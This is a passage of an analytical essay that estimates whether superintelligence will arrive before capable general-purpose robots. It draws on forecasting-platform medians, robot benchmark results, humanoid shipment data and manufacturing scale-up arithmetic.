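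The two medians don't determine how much of the 38 months is due to robotics. If AI passes the cognitive parts in 2028 and the assembly test in late 2030, robotics accounts for more than two years of the wait. If AI can pass the assembly test in 2029 but doesn't pass the cognitive parts until late 2030, robotics accounts for none of it.

If the platform's 28.1-month wait from weak AGI to superintelligence starts in September 2027, superintelligence arrives in early January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. This odd order makes sense if the assembly test is what delays general AI. Machines would then far surpass people at thinking before they could assemble what the test requires, and the lead would be negative.

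Another possible explanation is that the 357 people who forecast the wait may be a more bullish group than the forecasters for weak AGI (about 1,800) and general AI (about 1,900). Adding medians is also no more reliable than subtracting them, so the same forecasters' true median for superintelligence may well be later than January 2030.

### How long from general AI to superintelligence

Older surveys suggest a much longer wait. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first AI Impacts survey, in which the researchers' median answers were a 20% chance that global technological progress would dramatically increase within two years of HLMI and an 80% chance within 30 years. Only 29% thought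 the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, while half thought this unlikely or quite unlikely.

These answers predate today's AI systems, but more recent forecasters have also been cautious about acceleration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts put it at 20% and superforecasters at 8%. One estimate was only 18% even on the assumption that AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. If these groups are right, superintelligence could come well after AI that does much of its own research, which would give capable robots more time to arrive before superintelligence.

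In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers separate questions about AGI and superintelligence. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, 22.3% thought AGI already existed and a further 24.3% expected it within two years. For superintelligence, 5.9% thought it already existed, 20.6% expected it in six to ten years and 12.7% thought it might take more than 25 years. The poll's definition of AGI covered only intellectual tasks, so expectations about robots don't distort the comparison between AGI and superintelligence. But the researchers disagreed about whether AGI already exists, so they are unlikely to mean the same thing by the time between AGI and superintelligence.

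### What subtraction gives

The lead can take almost any value, depending on which of these dates are used. The table uses four robot dates and two AI dates. The Metaculus date is the superintelligence date derived above. The institute's date is for AGI, so its row gives a minimum lead.

| AI date | Robot date | Implied lead |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, January 2030 (Metaculus) | IKEA furniture, November 2029 (Metaculus) | +1.5 months |
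| Superintelligence, January 2030 (Metaculus) | Computer, February 2030 (Metaculus) | −1 month |
| Superintelligence, January 2030 (Metaculus) | Small house, August 2032 (Metaculus) | −2.6 years |
| Superintelligence, January 2030 (Metaculus) | Every occupation, 2098 (AI Impacts) | −68 years |
| AGI, 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Small house, August 2032 (Metaculus) | +18 years or more |

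The lead of 18 years combines an AI date from a cautious panel with a robot date from 16 volunteers on another platform, so it probably isn't anyone's opinion. An expert who doesn't expect AI to outperform office workers until 2050 would probably be surprised to see robots build a house unaided in 2032. The lead of minus 68 years has the opposite flaw, because it combines an early date for superintelligence with an extremely late one for robots. The 2098 date is also only an upper limit on when capable robots arrive, since most respondents who gave late dates for occupations may expect such robots long before the last occupation is automated.

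The forecasts also rest on different assumptions. AI Impacts told its respondents to assume that science continues without disruption, so their dates don't account for events such as a war that destroys chip factories, which could delay both robots and AI. The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives this century. The AI Impacts respondents also answered almost two years before the Metaculus forecasts in the table were made, and AI advanced a great deal in between.

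The Metaculus house forecast is probably the least bad basis for an estimate, since the dates for robots and superintelligence come from the same platform in the same month, and a house requires more than one manual skill. It has robots arriving two or three years after superintelligence, in line with Cotra and Greenblatt. But only 16 people made the robot forecast. Correcting the superintelligence date would probably shrink the gap, while a stricter test of capable robots would widen it.

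A platform could avoid most of these problems by asking the same forecasters one question, whether robots will build a small house on their own before superintelligence exists. Their answers would also reflect the correlation between the two dates.

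## Tests and deployments of robots

Metaculus forecasters expect robots to assemble IKEA furniture by late 2029 and to build a small house by August 2032. Robots in 2026 are far from capable of either. They do a few narrow jobs reliably, such as moving boxes in warehouses, but they usually fail when testers give them an ordinary task in an unfamiliar place.

### Fourteen tasks in early 2026

In February 2026, Epoch AI published *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a broad assessment of the best robot found for each of 14 tasks. Its scale has five steps: early research, significant limits in the lab, validated in the lab, pilot deployment and production deployment. In the table, "transfer" means coping with objects and places not included in the robot's training.

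| Task | Rating | Reliability | Speed | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits | 100% on four rigid plugs outside a case | 27 seconds per plug | Nobody has tried a full PC |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | A person does all the screwing | Unknown | None shown |
| Insert small objects (keys, laces) | Significant limits | 83% for lacing shoes | 3 to 5 times slower than a person | None shown |
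| Sort packages | Validated in lab | 95% claimed over one hour | About 4 times slower | None shown |
| Pick and place warehouse items | Production | Over 99% | Close to human | Many objects, fixed setting |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Unclear | 2.5 times slower for a sandwich | None shown |
| Water plants | Significant limits | Spills, wets leaves | Within 2 times | None shown |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits | No robot does the whole job | About 40% slower at loading dishes | Some new homes |
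| Take out the trash | Significant limits | No robot does the whole job | About 10 times slower | Little shown |
| Fold laundry | Validated in lab | 95% on T-shirts, 75% on jeans | 5 to 10 times slower or worse | New homes and items |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Often fails on the first try | Slow | New homes and items |
| Carry a person through a building | Pilot | Probably high | Walking pace or less | Mostly mapped buildings |
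| Deliver food | Pilot | High, but wheeled robots get stuck | About 7 km/h on wheels | Small zones |
| Inspect the seabed | Production | Probably well above 99% | 1.5 knots | Several organisations use it |

Robots do best where the surroundings are controlled or small errors do no harm. Reaching for a glass takes more precision than crossing a room, where a robot can safely be 10 centimetres off course. Thousands of autonomous trucks already haul material at remote mines. Warehouse owners can arrange the building around their robots, but the robots still need people's help. Amazon's picking arm, Vulcan, signals for help with items it can't handle, and an employee has to bring Boston Dynamics' box-unloading robot, Stretch, to each job.

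The furniture rating fits poorly with the Metaculus forecast, which would require furniture assembly to go from the lowest rating to a commercially available robot in less than four years. In the closest demonstration that Rivière and Denain found, a Berkeley robot positions one type of plank, with special handles on the last plank, while a person drives the screws.

Rivière and Denain consider transfer to new settings the main bottleneck, and few demonstrations test it. Since a capable robot must by definition handle most manual tasks, a test in a new setting is better evidence of when one will arrive than a higher score in a familiar setting. They consider speed a lesser obstacle. A robot that is four times slower than a person but works 20 hours a day still does five hours of human work. Price is not always prohibitive either. Unitree's G1 humanoid costs $13,500 and 1X's Neo $20,000, though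 Figure's humanoid costs $130,000 and Stretch an estimated $300,000 to $500,000. A $20,000 robot that did a household's cleaning would pay for itself in about two years if it replaced a weekly cleaner at $175 a visit.

### Robot foundation models

Most of the recent progress in handling objects comes from robot foundation models, neural networks that developers train on many robots and tasks and then adapt to a particular job. Many are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and produce arm movements. Rivière and Denain cite a Toyota Research Institute comparison, with 1,800 physical and 47,000 simulated runs, in which an adapted foundation model matched or beat models trained for a single task on nearly all tasks.

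Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, has some of the strongest evidence of transfer. Its π0.6 model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Its successor, π0.7, folded T-shirts using a large industrial arm with an 80% success rate, although the company had no folding data for that arm. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the company says this matches the success rate of experienced operators steering the arm through the task for the first time.

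The company also had π0.7 cook a sweet potato in an air fryer. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that success on the air-fryer tasks was 5% without guidance and 95% when a person guided the robot. The person did the planning but didn't control the arm remotely. The model couldn't make toast from a single command. It's debatable how new the air fryer was to the model, since similar appliances appeared in its training data.

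Robots can succeed much less often when conditions get messier. According to Rivière and Denain, Google DeepMind researchers used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot an easy version of lacing a shoe, and it succeeded 70% of the time. On a messier version, the success rate was 40%, even with 3,000 demonstrations.

Developers measured most of these figures themselves, on tasks they chose. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran a much harder test in September and October 2026. It compared five VLAs and three general AI systems (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. At each site, an evaluator made up a task from whatever was at hand. Two systems then attempted it in turn on the same robot, and the evaluator didn't know which was which.

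After 5,699 such comparisons, no system had a success rate above 13% in any category of task. The systems succeeded 30.7% of the time on tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% of the time on tasks rated 9 or 10. Two newer models have since replaced π0.5, Physical Intelligence's entry, so the best robots available may do somewhat better. Success rates in simulation are not much higher. In *WorldLeague* (2026), a benchmark that tested 13 systems on 60 simulated tasks, the top-scoring system completed 13 tasks.

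VLAs can do much better after training on the exact task. Nguyen and colleagues also trained each VLA on 100 demonstrations per task, which they had recorded on the same robot in the same place, and then ran 25 trials. The best average success rates were 82% on a cheap single arm, 84% on a research arm and 94% on a two-armed robot. Results still varied widely between tasks. One model opened a drawer every time but never put a marker in its holder, while another never opened the drawer but put the marker in its holder 88% of the time. On the Unitree G1 humanoid, no model ever completed any of the five tasks.

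The most interesting result for the lead time may be how well the general AI systems did. In 901 direct comparisons with the VLA on unfamiliar tasks, they made more progress in 394 and less in 265. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were 12.1 and 11.0 percentage points ahead of it on average, while Grok 4.7 was 7.5 points behind. Results were less favorable in tests by the AI company Anthropic, where language models did far better when they used a VLA to move the arm than when they controlled it directly. If general AI systems keep improving as robot controllers, the arrival dates of robots and superintelligence will be more closely correlated.

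### Demonstrations, remote operators and paying customers

A video of a robot doing a chore doesn't show whether a person was steering it. Rivière and Denain think 1X's plant-watering demonstration was probably not autonomous. Loki Robotics reports that its robots worked eight-hour cleaning shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, but that many unusual cases needed remote control. A remote-controlled demonstration is evidence that a robot's body can do the task, but it doesn't help predict when robots will do it alone.

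The best evidence of sustained autonomous work comes from folding cloth, an undemanding job. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention. The company's robot then folded over 200,000 towels in three months at a commercial laundry, 99% of them to an acceptable standard. Roughly 2,000 badly folded towels are tolerable, but the same error rate would be a serious problem in wiring houses.

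Physical Intelligence has started to sell access to its models. In October 2026, it invited other companies to upload their own data, adapt the models and run them on their own robots (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業* (中村, 2026) names two existing partners: Weave Robotics, which folds clothes at a San Francisco laundry, and Ultra, which packs warehouse orders. The customer still has to connect the robot, test it on site and deal with failures. One partner told Physical Intelligence that π0.6 had improved packing speed and reliability and meant "less fatigue for our remote intervention team", so the robots were doing commercial work but still had people on call to help them.

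Investment in robots is well ahead of sales. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reported the company's proposed valuation two weeks after the launch. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* says its forecasters expected investment in humanoids to fade, but it doubled to about $3 billion in 2025. The forecasters now watch whether customers renew their contracts, how often people have to intervene and how much maintenance the robots need. Those figures would be better evidence of when capable robots will arrive than another funding round, but companies publish few of them.

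### Why controllers are hard to train

Developers of language models could start with the enormous amount of text people had already written, but robotics companies have no comparable stock of robot movements and have to record their own. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson says that developers usually have a person steer a robot through a task hundreds of times, then train a model to imitate the recordings. A robot trained this way to handle socks may fail with a different sock, on a different table or under different lighting. Holson estimates that each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data, which turns days of collection into weeks or months.

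Robots can also learn by trial and error, but each trial takes real time and may break something, and someone has to put the objects back afterwards. Google once had a set of robot arms practising around the clock and later shut it down, according to Inference Magazine. Measuring progress also takes a lot of work. Nguyen and colleagues hired up to 30 full-time operators for a test with fewer than 12,000 runs on unfamiliar tasks.

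Simulation would remove most of the cost of testing robots if skills carried over to real machines. Skills carry over fairly well for navigation, where a robot mostly has to avoid touching things. Picking up a towel depends on friction, weight and the way cloth bunches, which are much harder to simulate. Small differences in cameras, calibration and lighting add to the error. A robot that has learned to fold towels very well in simulation can therefore still fumble when it handles real ones.

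### What the bodies lack

Robot hands have a weaker grip than human hands, and a better controller would not change that. According to Inference Magazine, an average man can lift about 20 kilograms in each hand, compared with 9 kilograms for NASA's Robonaut 2 hand and 4 for the Shadow hand, a well-known five-fingered design. Part of the problem is that the motors produce little force for their weight and perform worse as they shrink. In a motor small enough for a finger joint, much of the power turns into heat.

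Robot hands are further behind in touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while two of the robot hands in Inference Magazine's comparison have 17 and 94 sensors. Several groups are developing artificial skins and muscles, but hardware research has delays such as durability testing. Engineers may need a full month to learn whether a skin survives a month of hard use.

Batteries restrict where robots can work. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours, so a 20-hour working day would require ten charges or battery swaps. Wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on slopes and rough ground. There is less public evidence on repairs, the cost that worries Lee most.

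If a person can do a job by controlling a robot remotely but the software can't, the robot's body is good enough for that job and the software is the bottleneck. Nguyen and colleagues used a virtual-reality headset to steer a G1 humanoid through 100 demonstrations of each of five tasks, yet no model could complete any of the tasks. That supports Cotra's view that control software is the main problem, at least for simple tasks. It doesn't answer Lee's argument, because the testers picked tasks the robot could manage, and a few hundred runs won't show whether an elbow lasts a year.

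### Brooks on touch

Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argues that humanoid companies are collecting the wrong data. He says machine learning's great successes, in speech, images and text, each came after engineers had put the raw signal into a form that preserved what mattered. Speech recognition, for example, drew on decades of work by telephone engineers on which parts of a sound people need in order to understand it. Nobody has done the equivalent for touch. There is no standard way to record it, store it or play it back.

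Figure and Tesla plan to teach their robots manual skills from video of people at work. Brooks thinks video leaves out most of what hands do. He describes an experiment at Umeå University in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles and drops matches and takes about four times as long. He adds that nobody has yet built a jointed robot finger strong and durable enough for industrial use. In September 2025, he predicted that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. According to Scientific American, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told journalists in March that the problem was only a few years from being solved.

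Brooks sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in this argument. His date is also for humanoids only, and a capable robot could have wheels and grippers instead. The experiment can also support the other side. The woman did light the match, although she still had feeling in the rest of her hand and in her muscles, and a robot that takes four times as long would be acceptable in many jobs.

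The best reply to Brooks comes from his colleague Holson. In September 2025 Holson published 15 household challenges, choosing tasks he thought would require more than cameras and simple grippers. He expected the hardest to take a year or more. Within months, Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of them, including using a key and spreading peanut butter, without force sensors. A wrist camera shows the rubber fingers bending and the bread squashing, and the model can infer the force from that. Holson admits that he "wildly underestimated" what such robots could do.

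The robots were unreliable, and Rivière and Denain report an average success rate of about 52%. But they did several tasks without the force sensing that Holson had thought necessary. Work that a camera can't see remains an open problem. Holson says nobody knows yet how a robot without touch would find keys in a pocket, and the same difficulty arises inside a crowded computer case or behind a wall. Much repair work happens in places like these, so touch may matter more for running an industry without people than for folding laundry.

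### From 99% to unattended work

A robot with a 99% success rate can still need constant supervision. Suppose a robot handles 500 items an hour. At 99% it fails five times an hour, at 99.9% once every two hours, and at 99.99% once every 20 hours. Only the 99.99% robot could usually run unattended overnight. Errors also accumulate over long tasks. If a job has 100 steps and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time, independently, it finishes the job without an error only 37% of the time (0.99^100). To finish 99% of jobs without an error, it must get each step right about 99.99% of the time.

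Such reliability is also slow to verify. Nguyen and colleagues used 25 trials. A robot that succeeds in all 25 could still have a true success rate as low as 89%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 attempts takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure. One robot took 27 seconds to insert a plug, and at that speed 30,000 attempts would take more than nine days of non-stop testing in a single setting. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) adds that a good average can hide dangerous behaviour in rare situations, and recommends also recording human interventions and recoveries.

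Self-driving cars show how long this stage can last. Waymo's cars were on public roads in 2009, but Holson couldn't buy a ride until 2024. Lee's example of software at 99% dates from about the middle of that period. Cars are a demanding case because their mistakes can kill people, so a robot that folds towels should need less time.

Delivery robots are slower and less dangerous than cars, but they too have spread slowly. Rivière and Denain found wheeled robots delivering for Uber Eats in parts of Japan, four-legged ones delivering for Just Eat in the UK, and drones flying in a few American cities, all within small zones. The wheeled robots occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of a road. The firm then presumably has to pay someone to free the robot, which fits Lee's explanation for their slow spread.

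A capable robot has to be reliable, so these years of improvement come before its arrival date, T_R, and shorten any lead over superintelligence. If household robots in 2026 are where Waymo was in 2009, the same 15-year wait would end in 2041. Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six, or about 2032 at the earliest. That is still two years after the superintelligence date implied by the Metaculus medians, and a useful home robot might still be unable to do most manual work.

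## Production data and how fast robots could be manufactured

Once the first capable robots exist, companies will still have to build millions more, and superintelligence could arrive before they finish. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates in detail how fast production could grow if robots become able to do most manual tasks in the next few years. Denain and Rivière, the Epoch AI researchers who also wrote *Where Autonomy Works*, look first at earlier cases in which demand suddenly jumped, and then at how long factories take to build and which parts would run out.

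### Current output

Denain and Rivière estimate output in 2025, and how fast it had been growing since 2022, for five types of robot.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots (mostly vacuum cleaners) | 33 million | 3.5 years |

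Humanoid output would reach about 75 million in 2031 if it kept doubling every six months, but Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend. Growing from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than growing from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots can't do much useful work. They still count the trend as some evidence, since manufacturers have had little reason yet to invest in automated production lines.

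Estimates of more recent output vary widely. For the first half of 2026, the research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoids shipped worldwide (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026), while Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000. For China alone, one Chinese industry body claims over 30,000 (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026) and another claims over 40,000 (Global Times, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026). Different definitions of a humanoid may explain part of the gap.

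Counterpoint's figures are the most useful for measuring growth, because its count for 2025 matches the 16,000 that Denain and Rivière start from. Manufacturers shipped over 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026, bringing the nine-month total to over 38,000, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). Shipments in the first half averaged 11,000 a quarter, so the rise to 16,000 implies a doubling time of about eight months. The third-quarter rate is equivalent to 64,000 a year. If that rate doubles every nine months, output at the end of 2027 will be about 230,000 a year, close to the 200,000 that Denain and Rivière assumed in April.

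Buyers still want humanoids mostly for purposes other than manual labour. In the first half of 2026, over 60% went to entertainment, research or training-data collection, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses, according to Counterpoint. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from theme parks, shops and other public places, and IT之家 reports that factory and warehouse projects were still at the trial stage. Smart Analytics Global says that over 70% of shipments went to "industrial and commercial applications", but that category could include robots that greet visitors at theme parks.

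Market analysts expect about half a million humanoids a year by 2030. IDC (2026) forecasts over 510,000, Smart Analytics Global half a million, and Morgan Stanley 446,000 in China, not counting those manufacturers keep for themselves, according to a Shanghai Stock Exchange news item (2026). Such forecasts can go out of date quickly. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley expected Chinese sales of around 28,000 in all of 2026, but by the end of September worldwide shipments had passed 38,000, nearly all of them probably Chinese. The analysts presumably aren't assuming that robots will soon be able to do most manual work, which would change demand completely.

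### When demand suddenly jumps

To estimate the effect of such a change, Denain and Rivière collected cases of demand shocks, which are sudden jumps in demand that push manufacturers to expand much faster than before. The table gives the factor by which output grew each year.

| Case | Before the shock | After the shock |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
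| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 |
| First-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 |

In the cases considered most comparable, the shock multiplied the annual growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. That range excludes rubber, which had a higher multiplier, and drones, which had a lower one. Rubber production started from almost nothing and took four years to become an industry, despite wartime urgency and huge government funding. Drone makers started in small workshops without conventional factories and now produce over 2 million drones a year.

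A nine-month doubling time means output grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives an annual growth factor of 3.5 to 5.5. Three years of such growth would raise humanoid output from 200,000 a year to between 9 and 34 million, which Denain and Rivière round to 10 to 30 million.

It's unclear whether robot production would grow faster or slower than these precedents. A machine that could replace a large share of manual workers would probably attract far more money than tanks or shells did. But wartime governments can order a car maker to build aircraft, whereas a robot company has to outbid everyone else for factories, staff and parts.

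### Factories

Output can't rise far above its trend until new factories open. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if cost is not a constraint. Ten to twelve months is more usual there, and in most Western countries it takes two years or more. Western companies can save time by converting car factories, which takes six to ten months in the United States.

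The number of factories needed looks manageable. Agility Robotics, an American company, plans to make 10,000 humanoids a year in a 70,000-square-foot plant. Denain and Rivière assume it will produce 60% of that, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to the figure for cars. At that density, making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them, most without advanced skills.

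Tesla has since converted a car line to make robots, which provides a test of the conversion estimate. The last Model S and Model X cars left the line in Fremont, California, in early May 2026, and on 21 October Tesla announced that it had begun making its Optimus humanoid there, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). The conversion took less than six months, slightly faster than Denain and Rivière's range. Tesla designed the new line to make a million robots a year.

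However, starting a production line is much easier than running it at full speed. Tesla did not say how many robots it had built. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that growth would begin with "a shallow slope", according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) reports that reaching the full rate of 20,000 a week will take at least a year, and that about 10,000 components and production parts still need debugging. The first robots will go to an internal training programme. At Tesla's annual meeting, Musk said he expected a useful robot, made at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026). Even by Tesla's own account, about a year and a half separates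 the last car from the first useful robots in quantity.

### Gears and other parts

A line that makes a million humanoids a year would also use more gears than the world now produces. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, so each major joint needs a reducer, a set of gears that trades speed for force. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers. Planetary reducers suit load-bearing joints such as the thigh. Manufacturers make about 3 million of them a year, and the humanoid in Denain and Rivière's parts list has six, so world supply is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. The limit is the same for cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows, because manufacturers make about 2 million a year and each robot needs four.

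Those limits assume that no reducers go into industrial arms or other machines, so the real limits are lower. The next table makes the same assumption for other parts and also shows how much their supply would have to grow to build 10 million humanoids a year.

| Part | Humanoids a year at present supply | Growth needed for 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20 times |
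| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 10 times |
| Torque sensors, precise encoders | 1.25 million | 8 times |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 7 times |
| Ball screws, lead screws | 2.5 million | 4 times |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 3 times |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2 times |

Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are so plentiful that even a hundredfold increase in robot production would not exhaust them. Denain and Rivière also think their figures for sensors, screws and motors are probably too low, because manufacturers publish little about their output.

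Reducer production is easier to scale than chip production because reducers don't require clean rooms and their tolerances are in micrometres rather than nanometres. Denain and Rivière consider a fourfold increase by 2030 a reasonable minimum, and a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible after a demand shock. Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026) gives an estimate that shipments of strain wave reducers for robots in China will grow from 1.4 million in 2025 to 20.7 million in 2030. That 15-fold increase is within the higher range, though strain wave reducers are the less scarce type. One Shanghai company sold 95,000 complete robot joints in 2025 and told Global Times, in *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (2026), that it expected to ship over a million in 2026. At 20 to 40 joints per robot, a million is enough for 25,000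 to 50,000 humanoids.

Better hands would make the shortage worse. The robot in Denain and Rivière's parts list has fairly simple hands, while Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand. If most manufacturers copied Tesla, each humanoid might need at least three times as many reducers, including very small ones that existing suppliers may not have the capacity to make. But warehouse work doesn't require such hands, and a robot with two arms on a wheeled base needs no hips, knees or ankles, so the same supply of reducers would be enough for more robots.

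### The stock at the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière combine these limits in a scenario in which the demand shock comes at the end of 2027, when humanoid output is 200,000 a year. They judge output of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would require unusual luck, especially with reducers. These figures are lower than the 10 to 30 million that the historical cases suggest, mainly because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories.

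The number of robots in existence matters more for the lead than the rate of production. If output grows smoothly from P₀ to P₁ robots a year over T years, the number built in that time is

N = (P₁ − P₀) / g, where g = ln(P₁/P₀) / T

If production grows from 200,000 to 3 million robots a year over three years, g is 0.90 and N is 2.8 million / 0.90, or about 3.1 million robots. If it grows to 10 million a year instead, g is 1.30 and N is about 7.5 million.

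Assuming smooth growth overstates the total, because new factories come online late. The last column instead assumes that output stays at 200,000 throughout 2028 and that all the growth happens in 2029 and 2030.

| Output at the end of 2030 | Built in three years, smooth growth | Built in three years, flat in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million a year | 1.9 million | 1.5 million |
| 3 million a year | 3.1 million | 2.3 million |
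| 5 million a year | 4.5 million | 3.2 million |
| 10 million a year | 7.5 million | 5.2 million |

All of these are tiny compared with the human workforce. Denain and Rivière say only that billions of people do physical work, but 7.5 million robots would be less than 1% of even one billion workers. Robots can work longer hours than people. Even if each worked at human speed for 20 hours a day, 7.5 million could do the work of only about 19 million people on eight-hour shifts, or about 2% of a billion.

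A shorter lead would mean even fewer robots. If superintelligence arrived in January 2030, the date implied by the Metaculus medians, companies would have had two years since the shock. With flat output in 2028, they would have built between 600,000 and 800,000 robots. Existing humanoids, which Cotra notes could become useful overnight with better software, wouldn't add many. If output follows Denain and Rivière's assumptions, manufacturers will have made only about 200,000 by the end of 2027, and some of those will have worn out.

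### From millions to a billion

If growth slows after 2030, this arithmetic roughly matches Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. The table counts years from the demand shock, with production growing smoothly to 3 million or 10 million robots a year by the end of 2030.

| Growth after 2030 | Years to 100 million robots | Years to a billion robots |
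|---|---|---|
| Same pace as before | 5 to 7 | 7 to 9 |
| Output doubles every two years | 7 to 10 | 13 to 17 |

The first row requires output to keep doubling every six to nine months even after it reaches tens or hundreds of millions, so the second row seems more likely unless robots help build more robots. Neither row accounts for robots wearing out. A fleet of 100 million robots needs 20 million replacements a year if each robot lasts five years, and 100 million if each lasts only one. The repair problems Lee emphasises therefore also limit the size of the fleet.

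Lee also starts counting earlier than Denain and Rivière do. Cotra and Lee discuss a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. That prototype isn't reliable enough to count as a capable robot, so some of Lee's 10 to 20 years would pass before the lead begins. Denain and Rivière assume that engineers have already solved these problems when the demand shock happens.

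Benjamin Todd expects a much faster expansion. In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), he suggests that production could reach a billion robots a year within five years if companies converted existing industry, especially car factories. He expects costs to fall as output grows. If they fell 20% with each doubling, a typical rate across industries, ten doublings would cut the cost of a $100,000 robot to about $11,000 (0.8^10 is 0.107), and demand would be enormous at that price.

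Todd's claim about supply is harder to support than his claim about demand. To go from 200,000 robots a year to a billion in five years, output would have to double every five months. That is slightly faster than in any of the six historical cases, and the growth would have to continue for longer than most wars last. Todd bases his estimate on the amount of material that car makers process, and a car contains far more material than a humanoid does. Denain and Rivière use floor space, and by that measure a car factory could make only about as many humanoids as it did cars. Making a billion a year would then take about 2,000 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

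The build-up might go faster if capable robots arrived later than 2027. If the analysts' forecast for 2030 is right, a demand shock at the end of that year would start from production of 500,000 humanoids a year rather than 200,000. The same proportional growth would produce between 8 and 19 million robots in three years. That is still under 2% of a billion workers, and superintelligence would have had three more years to arrive first.

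Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots building robots and superintelligent AI directing the work, though either could make production much faster. They expect robots building robots to matter only after companies have deployed many capable robots, and they assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers are in charge throughout. Leaving out superintelligence is reasonable for a positive lead, because by definition it doesn't exist yet during those years. But AI short of superintelligence could still design production lines, find suppliers and train staff, and they don't estimate how much time that would save.

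## Growth arguments that superintelligence comes first

Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots ordinary companies could build under ordinary managers. Forethought considers a later period, when AI directs the work and robots eventually build the factories that make more robots. It expects this industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion and to run more slowly. If so, superintelligence would probably exist well before robots at scale. But superintelligence might not come before the first capable robots, and some of the arguments for a very fast industrial explosion are reasons to think it wouldn't.

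### Starting later and arriving later

Besides the shortage of data and the practical obstacles in robotics, Forethought points out that the most important cognitive work is fairly narrow. To automate AI research, AI has to write code, choose experiments and interpret the results. An industry that copies itself also has to dig, weld, wire, haul and repair.

AI is also improving faster than robots. The computing power per dollar of AI chips doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles at least once a year. Together, these trends double the amount of AI a dollar buys in about eight months. Forethought guesses that robot technology takes one to four years to double in efficiency. It cites Goldman Sachs, which reported that robot costs had recently fallen by 40% in a year, more than the 15% to 20% it had forecast. The number of robots also grows more slowly, because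 building a complex factory takes longer than training an AI system, and a trained system can run as millions of copies.

Faster improvement doesn't guarantee an earlier arrival, since superintelligence may have further to go. Let W_S be the wait from the automation of cognitive work to superintelligence, and W_R the wait from the same date to capable robots. The lead is then

L = W_S − W_R

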